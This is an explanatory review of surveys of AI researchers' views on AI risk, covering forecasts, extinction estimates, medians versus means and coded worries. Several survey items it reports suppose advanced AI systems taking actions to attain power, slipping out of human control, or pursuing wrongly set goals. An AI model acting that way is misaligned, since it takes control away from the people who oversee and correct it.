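# What surveys show about machine learning researchers' views on AI risk and regulation

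## Who has been asked about AI risk and regulation, and how?

AI researchers have been surveyed about the future and dangers of artificial intelligence since at least 1972. That year, the computer scientist Donald Michie polled 67 British and American colleagues on when machines would reach adult human intelligence and on the risk of an eventual machine "takeover" of human affairs, according to Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Later polls were often small. One at a 2009 conference had 21 respondents, and another in 2011 had 35. Müller and Bostrom's own questionnaire drew 170 responses in 2012 and 2013, and by 2024 a single survey had drawn more than 4,000.

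### Reasons for asking researchers

AI researchers build the systems, advise governments and appear in the press as authorities. They can also act on their opinions: in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) cite a petition that more than 3,000 Google employees signed in the summer of 2018 against the company's part in Project Maven, a US Department of Defense computer-vision project. Zhang and colleagues expect researchers to influence the rules for AI much as earlier scientists influenced the rules for nuclear weapons and chlorofluorocarbons, but they found little evidence about what AI researchers think.

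Other survey teams want to draw on researchers' knowledge of the technology. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues argue that people who have watched AI advance from the inside should be able to make educated guesses about where it is going. They add that AI researchers are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and may know little about the non-technical forces that affect its course.

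In public, a few prominent people are taken to represent the whole profession, and they disagree sharply. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99 percent, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who puts it at effectively zero. Their estimates don't show how the views of thousands of less quoted researchers are spread out between the two. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, ran a survey from University College London (the UCL survey) largely because they thought a few powerful voices dominated the debate and wanted to know whether researchers at large shared those voices' priorities.

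Researchers also misjudge one another's views. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, to guess their colleagues' opinions. Their guesses were inaccurate on a wide range of issues.

The main surveys fall into three kinds. Some ask for forecasts, some for attitudes, and some ask researchers to reflect on their own field.

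### Forecasts

Like Müller and Bostrom, AI Impacts, the Berkeley research organization where Grace works, asks respondents for dates and probabilities. Its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys used nearly the same questionnaire. Their best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts asks respondents to ignore advantages that come from simply being human, such as being accepted on a jury, to think of "feasibility, not adoption", and to assume that science continues without major disruption.

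A related question concerns full automation of labor, the point at which all occupations are fully automatable. An occupation counts as fully automatable once machines could do the whole job without human help, at a higher standard and a lower cost than people. Here too, the test is whether machines could do the work, regardless of whether employers use them. The two milestones seem almost the same, except that one is defined by tasks and the other by occupations, yet respondents place them decades apart.

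Müller and Bostrom used a less demanding definition of HLMI than AI Impacts did, a machine able to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Dates from the two sources therefore refer to different events. Müller and Bostrom coined the term because they feared that familiar ones such as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) would associate the questionnaire with a particular group. Forecasts about AGI are also hard to compare, because O’Donovan and colleagues left the term undefined, while Field defined it as AI that is better than the best human scientists at science, technology, engineering and mathematics research.

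Grace and colleagues collected each person's forecast as three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of the respondents were given probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent and filled in the years, while the rest were given years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and filled in the probabilities. The team then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50 percent.

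The date at which the averaged curve reaches 50 percent can be misleading when respondents disagree sharply. If half of them were certain that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist by 2030 and the other half were certain that it would not exist before 2100, the curve would reach 50 percent in 2030 and stay there for seventy years, even though no respondent ever thought the chance was 50 percent.

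Müller and Bostrom summarized their respondents' answers more simply, using the median (the middle answer when all answers are put in order) and the mean (the sum of the answers divided by their number). For the year with a 50 percent chance of HLMI, the median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers raised the mean but not the median. Both figures exclude the seven people who chose "never" at this probability.

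Forecast questions like these show how unsure each respondent is, and repeating them shows whether expectations change. The answers don't include reasons, and a predicted date for HLMI doesn't show whether the respondent looks forward to it or dreads it. AI Impacts therefore asks separately about good and bad outcomes. In one item, the extinction question, it asks for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

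O'Donovan and colleagues argue that this approach treats respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides the range of their opinions and leaves no room for other ways of describing risk. This is a reasonable objection to a single headline date but a weaker one to the underlying data, because each person gives three probabilities, which record a kind of doubt that an agree-or-disagree answer cannot.

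The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also collects forecasts, but repeatedly from the same people. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), introduced in the white paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments) every month.

### Attitudes

Attitude surveys measure what researchers currently trust, fear or approve of. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues asked researchers to suppose that certain organizations had the power to "strongly shape the development and use of advanced AI". Respondents rated how much they trusted each one to do so in the public's best interests, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Each person rated five organizations, drawn at random from a list that included the United Nations, Google and the US government. A 2018 survey of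 2,000 US adults had included similar questions, so the team could compare researchers with the public.

The resulting averages rank the organizations by trust but do not show what respondents would want a trusted organization to do, which is more useful for a legislator to know. An organization can also change between surveys. OpenAI announced its change from a non-profit to a "capped-profit" company in March 2019, after the public had answered and before the researchers did.

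The UCL survey included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 non-blank answers by hand under 51 codes. Open questions can reveal worries that the questionnaire's designers did not think to list, but they are poor at measuring how seriously people take worries they do not mention. A researcher who sees a one-in-ten chance that AI destroys humanity may still, without contradiction, answer "disinformation", so the answers to this question and the answers to the extinction question cannot be used to refute each other.

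Three more surveys belong here:

- Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the answers of 1,013 AI experts with those of 5,410 US adults, on regulation among other things.
- Bao (2022), in *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, asked US-based scientists about AI's risks and benefits and about who should have a say in regulating it. Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a comparison with the public in 2025.
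- Field asked for agreement or disagreement with nine statements, among them "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". Respondents rated the statements twice, before and after reading a short passage on AI that a computer had picked for them at random from four.

### Researchers on their own field

Michael and colleagues gave respondents statements about NLP, such as "Currently, the field focuses too much on scaling up machine learning models". Respondents chose one of four answers from "agree" to "disagree". The team deliberately offered no neutral option, though people could say the question was ill-posed, say they knew too little, or decline to answer. Respondents then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, in steps of 20 percentage points.

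By comparing respondents' own views with their guesses about colleagues' views, one can check whether a supposed consensus exists. Michael and colleagues write that a majority vote cannot resolve issues such as whether NLP puts too much into scaling. They checked the guesses against the answers of the people who took part, 58 percent of whom were in the United States, compared with 35 percent of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society. Some of the gap between guesses and results may therefore come from who answered rather than from misjudgment of colleagues.

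The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence used a survey for a similar purpose in its report on the future of AI research (AAAI (2025)). A panel of 24 senior researchers wrote chapters on 17 themes, and 475 people from the association's community answered questions on the themes they chose. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning, and 36 percent answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, on how far AI's reputation matches its abilities. A percentage in the AAAI report can therefore be based on well under 200 people, most likely those with the strongest interest in the theme.

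Most of the surveys mix different kinds of questions, so the table sorts each one by its main purpose. Michael and colleagues included a statement that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war. AI Impacts asked how much concern various harms deserve, and the 2019 governance survey had a forecasting section.

| Survey | Field dates | Sampling frame | Answers | Kind and main subject |
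|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | Two conference audiences, Greek AI association, 100 top-cited AI authors | 170 | Forecasts: arrival and effects of HLMI |
| 2019 governance survey (Zhang and colleagues) | Sept 16–Oct 13, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 524 | Attitudes: trust, ethics, governance |
| Bao | March–April 2022 | US corresponding authors of AI articles, 2010–2020 | 2,352 | Attitudes: risks, benefits, voice in regulation |
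| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | Open call; results cover authors of two or more recent ACL papers | 327 | Reflection: disputes within NLP |
| AI Impacts 2022 (Grace and colleagues) | June 12–Aug 3, 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 738 | Forecasts: milestones, outcomes |
| AI Impacts 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Oct 5–24, 2023 | Authors at five conferences and one journal | 2,778 | Forecasts: milestones, outcomes |
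| UCL survey (O’Donovan and colleagues) | June 20–July 22, 2024 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv | 4,260 | Attitudes: worries, benefits, responsibility |
| Pew Research Center | Aug 14–Oct 31, 2024 | US-based authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences | 1,013 | Attitudes: comparison with the public |
| AAAI | Report of March 2025 | AAAI community | 475 | Reflection: 17 research themes |
| Field | Paper of 2025 | Mostly NeurIPS authors, plus PhD students and safety researchers | 111 | Attitudes: reasons for disagreement on risk |
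| LEAP | Monthly since summer 2025 | Standing panel | 277 experts in Wave 2 | Forecasts: abilities and effects of AI |

### Five meanings of "AI researcher"

A sampling frame is the list from which a survey team selects people to invite. The frames in the table differ much more than the common label "AI researchers" suggests.

The narrowest group surveyed is researchers who recently had a paper accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. For their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues added people who had published at the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI or in the journal JMLR. These researchers are central to the field's technical work, but many others who work on AI never publish in these places.

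People who write AI papers in general are a far larger and more mixed group. O'Donovan and colleagues used arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers without waiting for peer review, to identify 165,226 people who had written papers in four AI-related categories since 2020. The list includes scientists who only apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI's effects. Bao used the Web of Science, an index of scholarly publications, and kept only corresponding authors (those who handle a paper's correspondence) at US institutions. Fewer than half of Bao's respondents named computer and information science as one of their fields, and 19 percent named medical science.

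Other surveys selected respondents by their membership of a professional society. About a fifth of AAAI's respondents were students, whereas the Greek association that Müller and Bostrom approached admitted only published researchers.

No survey in the table specifically targeted company staff. The samples include them as authors, members or speakers, and always as a minority. In the AAAI survey, 19 percent of respondents gave corporate research as their main affiliation. In Bao's survey, 16.5 percent were industry scientists and engineers, and in the UCL survey, 23 percent worked in industry or the public sector. None of these figures is specific to staff at the few companies that build the most advanced systems, whose opinions might matter most for regulation.

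Pew defines "AI experts" as people who live in the United States, whose work or research relates to AI, and who presented or published at one of 21 conferences in 2023 or 2024. The conferences include NeurIPS and AAAI, but also the AI in Finance Summit New York, the AI and Big Data Expo and a conference on algorithms in government. The definition can therefore include trade-event speakers who have never trained a model, and it excludes even leading researchers who live abroad. LEAP uses "expert" more loosely still. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks. LEAP's figures for "experts" thus mostly reflect the opinions of people outside computer science.

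The groups overlap, but the exact extent is unknown. A NeurIPS author in California could have received invitations from AI Impacts, Pew and Field, and also from the UCL team if they had a paper on arXiv. Adding up respondents across surveys would therefore count some people more than once. The overlap between the Pew and UCL groups is limited, however, because Pew emailed 7,933 people. Even if all of them had posted AI papers on arXiv, they would make up less than 5 percent of the authors the UCL team found there.

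The response rate is the share of invited people who respond, and it depends on whether unfinished questionnaires count. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors and report a rate of 7.6 percent, which matches the 7,595 questionnaires started. Counting only the 5,318 finished would give 5.3 percent.

### Asking again

One way to learn whether opinions change is a repeated cross-section, in which survey teams put the same question to a fresh sample each time, as AI Impacts has done. If the average answer changes, either people have changed their minds or different people have answered. The 2023 survey sampled from more venues, which raised the concern that a change in the sample could explain a change in the results. Grace and colleagues checked this by comparing researchers who had published at the new venues with those who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, and found that their opinions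 were similar.

In a panel, the same people answer the same question at different times, so researchers can track how each person's views change. The 2019 governance survey had a small panel element, because Zhang and colleagues also invited people who had taken part in the 2016 AI Impacts survey. LEAP is a panel by design. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which covers the eighth wave, reports for the first time new answers to a question from the first wave, on AI's impact on society by 2040. Panel members may drop out, and those who stay in LEAP spend part of every month thinking about the future of AI, which could in time make them less representative of their colleagues.

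## How likely do researchers think a catastrophe caused by AI is?

In October 2023, the AI Impacts survey collected 1,321 answers on the chance that AI causes human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, so researchers appear much more worried if one reports the mean. The survey also asked every participant a broader question, which covered both the chance of disaster and the good they expected from advanced AI.

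### Five outcomes of HLMI

Grace and colleagues told participants to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, and asked how good or bad its overall impact on humanity would be in the long run. Respondents divided 100 percent among five outcomes. Only the two extremes came with an example, "rapid growth in human flourishing" at one end and "human extinction" at the other. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the results for the 2,704 people who answered:

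| Outcome of HLMI | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| Good on balance | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| Bad on balance | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |

Each respondent's answers had to add up to 100 percent, so the means do too. The medians add up to only 75 percent, because the person with the median answer for one outcome usually doesn't have the median answer for the others. The median column therefore doesn't represent the opinion of one typical researcher.

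Researchers also had to assume that HLMI will exist, so the 5 percent is the chance of an extremely bad outcome if HLMI arrives. Those who doubt that it ever will could have a lower overall estimate of the danger from HLMI.

On average, respondents gave a combined 52 percent chance to the two good outcomes and 27 percent to the two bad ones. Sixty-eight percent, whom Grace and colleagues call net optimists, thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48 percent still gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, compared with 58 percent of all respondents.

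These percentages imply that about 33 percent of all respondents were net optimists who gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance, while about 25 percent gave it that much without being net optimists. So most of the researchers who gave the worst outcome at least a 5 percent chance still expected HLMI to turn out well. Similarly, 59 percent of net pessimists gave the extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

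In a blog post on the results, AI Impacts wrote that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". This is fair if any probability above zero counts, since 64 percent of respondents gave both the best and worst outcomes some chance. It is slightly overstated if the threshold is 5 percent, because just over half of the net optimists gave the worst outcome a lower probability than that.

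A 5 percent threshold is also quite low. Someone who thinks a disaster is unlikely but does not want to rule it out might well write 5 percent without much reason to choose it over 2 or 8. Thirty-eight percent of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance, and Grace and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that one in ten gave it at least 25 percent.

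### The extinction question

About half of the participants received the main extinction question, which was how likely future advances in AI are to cause human extinction or a comparably lasting and severe "disempowerment" of humanity. Respondents were told to assume that HLMI would exist for the question about five outcomes, but not for this one.

The answers varied widely. According to Grace and colleagues, the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the mean, was 23 percentage points, which is more than the mean. The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers, was 19 points. Since the median was 5 percent, the middle half must have started between 0 and 5 percent and ended between 19 and 24 percent, so a quarter of respondents gave a probability of at least 19 percent.

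Half of the survey's respondents considered the risk small or nonexistent, giving estimates of 5 percent or less. Since the mean across all respondents was 16.2 percent, the other half must have averaged between 27 and 32 percent.

The question asks about "disempowerment" as well as extinction. Disempowerment could include a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of what happens to them, and the published results don't separate the probability respondents gave to that from the probability they gave to extinction. The question also has no deadline, so a respondent could be thinking of the next twenty years or the next thousand, though a version limited to the next 100 years had the same median. It is therefore imprecise to report that "researchers see a 5 percent chance of extinction," even if 5 percent is the right summary of their answers.

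The median answer to both questions was 5 percent. Grace and colleagues take this as a hint that people who imagined an extremely bad outcome of HLMI mostly had extinction or disempowerment in mind. The means differ, at 9 percent for the extremely bad outcome and 16.2 percent for the extinction question. If anything, one would expect the first to be higher, because "extremely bad" includes other disasters too. The format may explain part of the difference. People who have to divide 100 percent among five outcomes may give the worst one less than they would if asked about it alone. Some may also have been thinking of dangers from AI that falls short of HLMI, which only the extinction question covers.

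### How the same answers produce opposite headlines

An invented example shows why the median and the mean are so far apart. Suppose ten researchers answer the extinction question with 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 percent. The median is 5 percent, because the fifth and sixth answers are both 5. The answers add up to 163, so the mean is 16.3 percent. These figures are almost exactly the same as those from the real survey.

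The two highest answers account for 120 of the 163 percentage points in the total. If the person who answered 70 percent had answered 20 percent, the mean would have dropped to 11.3 percent, but the median would have stayed the same. Because answers can't fall below zero, low answers can't lower the mean as much as the highest answers raise it.

A journalist could truthfully write either of these headlines about the ten researchers:

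- "AI experts put risk of human catastrophe at one in six"
- "Typical AI expert sees only a 5 percent risk of catastrophe"

The problem remains if we count people instead of averaging their answers. Six of the ten gave at least 5 percent, and six gave 5 percent or less, because the two who answered exactly 5 percent are in both groups. In the real survey, the median was 5 percent, so at least half of the answers were 5 percent or higher and at least half were 5 percent or lower, and writers can choose which of these to put in the headline.

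"Half of researchers give at least 5 percent" is also a different claim from "researchers think the risk is 5 percent". The first depends only on how many people answered 5 percent or more, so it would still be true of the ten researchers if everyone who answered more than 5 percent had answered 90. The second suggests that researchers agree on a number, but only two of the ten chose 5 percent, and none chose a number close to the mean.

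The median describes a typical respondent better than the mean does, but the mean suits someone who needs a single probability that gives every respondent's opinion equal weight, for instance to decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster. A minority with high estimates strongly affects the mean, so it can mislead if those people didn't think carefully about their answers.

The median could also have been very different if a small share of respondents had changed their answers. On the main extinction question, the median was 5 percent, but 47 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. No more than about 3 percent can therefore have given an answer between 5 and 10, perhaps because people prefer round numbers. If three or four more in every hundred had answered 10 instead of 5, the median would have doubled. The results were similar to this on a differently worded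 version of the question, where 51 percent gave at least 10 percent and the median was 10 percent. The 47 percent figure is probably the most informative single result from this survey, because it shows that researchers are divided.

### How respondents regard the risk

The probability a researcher gives for a catastrophe doesn't show how much they worry about it. In the UCL survey, few researchers named existential risk as their main worry. Grace and colleagues also asked 671 of their participants to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven percent said "almost entirely" and 44 percent "to a large extent". So a majority attributed such concerns largely to misunderstanding, although a majority in the same survey also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. The two results are consistent if respondents were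 thinking of the general public's concerns, or of concerns other than extinction, but the question did not specify whose concerns it meant or which ones.

One survey result may help explain why most respondents do not give higher probabilities. About 650 participants rated how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance". Grace and colleagues point out that this trait is central to a prominent argument for extinction-level danger, in which AI systems seek power to achieve their goals and people lose control of them. However, respondents disagreed about how likely the trait was, and the question concerned only 2043, whereas the extinction question had no time limit.

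### Estimates from other surveys

Estimates from other surveys around the same time were mostly lower, and Grace and colleagues compare several with their own. In the 2019 governance survey, which used the same five outcomes, the median probability for "extremely bad" was 2 percent. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues, AI experts gave a median probability of 3 percent that AI would drive humanity extinct by 2100. The tournament question was narrower than the AI Impacts one because it had a deadline and left out disempowerment. The tournament also had few AI experts, and the margin of error ran from about 0.5 to 10 percent, so the result is compatible with the 5 percent from AI Impacts.

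In 2023, the polling firm Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". Twenty percent were extremely optimistic and 52 percent somewhat optimistic, while 15 percent were somewhat pessimistic and 2 percent extremely pessimistic. The combined 72 percent who were optimistic is close to the 68 percent of net optimists in the AI Impacts survey. But the professors had no way to express a mixed view. Judging by the AI Impacts results, many of them might have given extinction a chance of 5 percent or more if asked.

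### A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war

In May and June 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT, Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) whether they agreed that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The question did not ask for a probability. Of those who took a side, 36 percent agreed at least weakly. Seventy-three percent thought that automation could plausibly change society this century on at least the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

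The 36 percent can't be converted into a probability, because a researcher who sees a 1 percent chance of such a catastrophe may call it plausible, while another who sees a 5 percent chance may not. The sample was also small. Of the about 6,300 people who met the survey's publication requirement, 327 responded.

Many respondents criticized the item, and they disagreed with it for different reasons. Some considered "all-out nuclear war" far too strong and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues conclude that the share who are seriously concerned about AI's negative impacts is higher than 36 percent. That is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that more than 36 percent thought a disaster on this scale was possible. Other respondents objected to the idea that AI makes "decisions" at all. In their view, every such decision goes back to people, who choose the training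 data, how the system is designed and tested, and whether to use it. Someone with this view could have disagreed with the statement and still believed that people using AI might cause a catastrophe.

As in the AI Impacts survey, some respondents were both hopeful and fearful. Eighty-seven percent expected NLP research to have a positive impact on the world in future, and 23 percent both expected this and considered a nuclear-level catastrophe plausible. Well over half of those who thought a catastrophe plausible were therefore optimistic about their own field. Michael and colleagues suggest that these people may think the potential benefits large enough to outweigh even a threat to civilization. A simpler possibility is that they expected the danger to come from other kinds of AI, since one statement was about NLP and the other about AI in general. Respondents who were optimistic about NLP's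 future impact were less likely to find a catastrophe plausible than those who were not (32 percent compared with 60 percent).

Respondents correctly expected their colleagues to be split on whether AGI should be an important concern for NLP researchers (58 percent agreed) and on whether recent work was a significant step toward it (57 percent). But they underestimated, by more than 15 percentage points, how many of their colleagues thought NLP had done good in the past. Michael and colleagues suspect that pessimists are overrepresented in public debate. They also mention another possible explanation, that people who are unsure tend to guess near 50 percent and so underestimate any opinion that nearly everyone shares.

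## Which harms worry researchers most?

In the summer of 2024, the UCL survey team let respondents name the one thing that most worried them about AI, rather than asking them how likely extinction was. Few of the 3,718 answers mentioned extinction. Far more were about what people do with AI, such as committing crimes, using it carelessly or spreading fake news.

### Answers in researchers' own words

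O'Donovan and colleagues first tried to sort the answers with software that groups texts by topic, but it didn't help. One researcher then read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 category codes. The team discussed and refined these into a list of 51, including one for answers that didn't address the question and one for answers that fitted nowhere else. Each answer could receive up to three codes. The table lists the eight most common codes, followed by four that concern advanced AI or control over it.

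| Code | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing workers or reducing job opportunities |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% | Non-experts misunderstanding AI |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% | Changes in relationships, norms and social structures |
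| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair outcomes |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

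Many people named several worries although the question called for one, so the shares for all the categories add up to about 137 percent. No worry dominated, and the most common, malicious use, appeared in just over one in ten answers. Existential risk ranked sixteenth, with about 126 answers.

Some of the worries are not about harm from AI. Public misunderstanding and hype each came up more often than bias, so a fair number of researchers worry most about what other people believe about AI. Another 1.0 percent feared that progress might stall, and 1.4 percent said that nothing worried them. The codes give only the topic of each answer, so the one for regulation (4.0 percent) covers both people who fear too little regulation and people who fear too much.

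### The "only 3 percent" headline

O'Donovan and colleagues write in their abstract that "only 3% of AI researchers prioritise existential risks". An article by Karanam, a member of the team, is headlined "Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not". The headline goes too far, because the survey question was only about people's chief worry.

The 3 percent also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. The team could have coded a fear that people would build a superintelligent machine and lose control of it as existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI or disempowerment, or as up to three of these at once. Between 4.0 and 10.4 percent of answers received at least one of these four codes. The upper figure is the sum of the four shares, which counts an answer with two of the codes twice. The lower figure is the share for alignment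 and control, and it would be correct if every answer with one of the other three codes also had that one.

The true figure is probably closer to the maximum. The codes for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8 percent. O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25 percent of answers had at least one of these codes, so few answers had more than one. With a similar overlap, between 9 and 10 percent of answers would be about advanced AI or control over it, almost as many as were about malicious use. The overlap could be larger here, since people who fear extinction often do so because they expect to lose control of AI.

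Not all of these answers were about a catastrophe. One respondent under "alignment and control" worried about high-stakes decisions made with AI that might not serve our interests, which could happen with the systems of 2024. An example answer under "advanced AI" was only "I think the most interesting one is AGI." A fair summary is that about 3 percent wrote about catastrophic or irreversible harm, and perhaps 10 percent about advanced AI or control over it.

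Merging codes would also raise the totals for other worries. Misinformation, manipulation, low-quality AI content and the difficulty of telling AI from human work add up to 12.5 percent. The team's main finding still holds, because most researchers' first worry is something other than existential risk however the answers are grouped. But O'Donovan and colleagues merged the codes for how people use AI when they described the results and left existential risk on its own in the headline figure, which makes the contrast look sharper than it is.

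Another difficulty is that some codes describe causes, such as malicious use, while others describe outcomes, such as existential risk. A researcher who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus that kills billions of people could fall under either code, depending on which part they wrote down.

### Eleven scenarios rated for concern

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents did not have to choose a single worry. Grace and colleagues showed 1,345 participants eleven scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The options were none, a little, substantial and extreme. These five scenarios had the largest shares of respondents who chose "substantial" or "extreme":

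- AI makes it easy to spread false information, for example with deepfakes (86 percent).
- AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale (79 percent).
- AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73 percent).
- Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations (73 percent).
- AI worsens economic inequality by benefiting some people far more than others (71 percent).

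Grace and colleagues also ranked all eleven scenarios from most to least extreme concern. A scenario in which a powerful AI system causes a catastrophe because its goals were "not set right" came seventh, behind unjust treatment caused by biased systems. The lowest-ranked scenario was one in which people struggle to find meaning in their lives once machines do nearly all the work. For each scenario, though, at least a third of participants thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern, according to AI Impacts.

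Forty-seven percent of the researchers were at least substantially concerned that near-full automation would leave most people "economically powerless". In two 2023 polls of Americans, 50 percent (YouGov) and 68 percent (Harvard CAPS and Harris) were concerned about AI causing unemployment. Grace and colleagues compare these results and suggest that the differences may come partly from how severe an outcome each poll described. A researcher could expect many layoffs and still doubt that most people will end up powerless.

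Grace and colleagues also point out that a scenario can be concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that the answers don't show which reason respondents had in mind. Deepfakes were already common in 2023, so their likelihood was not in doubt. A catastrophe caused by an AI system with the wrong goals would be far worse but is much less certain, and a researcher who expects such systems only after 2053 could reasonably have rated it as a low concern.

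### Why the two surveys do not contradict each other

At least a third of the AI Impacts participants thought a catastrophe caused by a misdirected AI system deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 3.4 percent of the UCL answers named existential risk. Most of this gap comes from differences in the questions. UCL respondents named their chief worry in writing and could also select as many items as they liked from a list of possible negative impacts, and the two formats gave very different results. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 77 percent selected misinformation and fake news from the list, but only 8.8 percent of the written answers mentioned misinformation. Sixty-five percent selected the use of personal data without consent, but only 4.0 percent of the written answers were about privacy.

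Researchers can worry about a harm without mentioning it in a written answer. Only about one in ten wrote about misinformation, but it was nine times as common when researchers were given a list. Researchers who didn't write about existential risk may also worry about it, but one can't assume that it would have been nine times as common on a list too, since researchers agree much less about it than about misinformation.

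Researchers who give extinction a 5 percent chance but worry more about misinformation may think that misinformation is already doing damage, that extinction is a long way off, or that their own work can affect only misinformation.

It is still surprising how many researchers must see a real chance of extinction and yet name another main worry. On the main extinction question in the AI Impacts survey, 47 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. If the UCL respondents would have answered that question the same way, at least nine in ten of those who gave 10 percent or more must have named something other than existential risk as their main worry. More than three-quarters must have named a worry outside all four codes on advanced AI and control.

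The comparison is rough because the two samples differ. But a 5 percent chance of extinction, taken literally, amounts to about 400 million expected deaths, and a 10 percent chance to twice that. Someone who had thought this through would need a good reason to worry more about fake news. Some respondents may have had one, particularly if they were thinking of a loss of control in the distant future. Others probably gave a round number that had little effect on what they worry about. The UCL results don't contradict the probabilities researchers give, but they are a reason to be cautious about how firmly researchers hold them.

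Direct questions have the opposite weakness, since they can suggest an idea that respondents might not have thought of. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics object to the way AI Impacts framed its questions about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies in part that respondents gave similar answers to four differently worded questions, which makes it unlikely that the result depends on the wording of one question. However, all four questions mention extinction, so they can't show what people would have said without the prompt. The main advantage of the UCL question is that it had no such prompt.

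The results also depend on who is asked and about what. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews from August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers from universities and from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. None of the UCL codes is specifically about this risk. However, the interviewees could name several risks, and they knew that the interview was about automated research. They were also a small group, interviewed a year after the UCL respondents, and many of them were much closer to the most advanced systems than a typical UCL respondent. Opinions may have changed further since then. A newer survey, described in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic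 risk* (2026), suggests that unease about the pace of AI now extends well beyond safety campaigners.

### The balance of risk and benefit

The UCL team also asked whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Eighty-seven percent of researchers thought the benefits were greater or the two were balanced, and 9 percent thought the risks were greater. When the Office for National Statistics (ONS) surveyed the British public in 2023, the figures were 57 and 28 percent.

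According to Tech Brew, the 87 percent combines the 54 percent of researchers who saw more benefits than risks with the 33 percent who thought the two were roughly equal. It would be just as accurate to report that nearly half of the researchers did not say the benefits of AI outweigh its risks.

O'Donovan and colleagues warn against reading the comparison with the public too precisely, because their survey was global and the ONS survey covered one country. They found no substantial differences between researchers in the UK and the rest on any major issue. This addresses the difference in geography, but the public also answered a year earlier.

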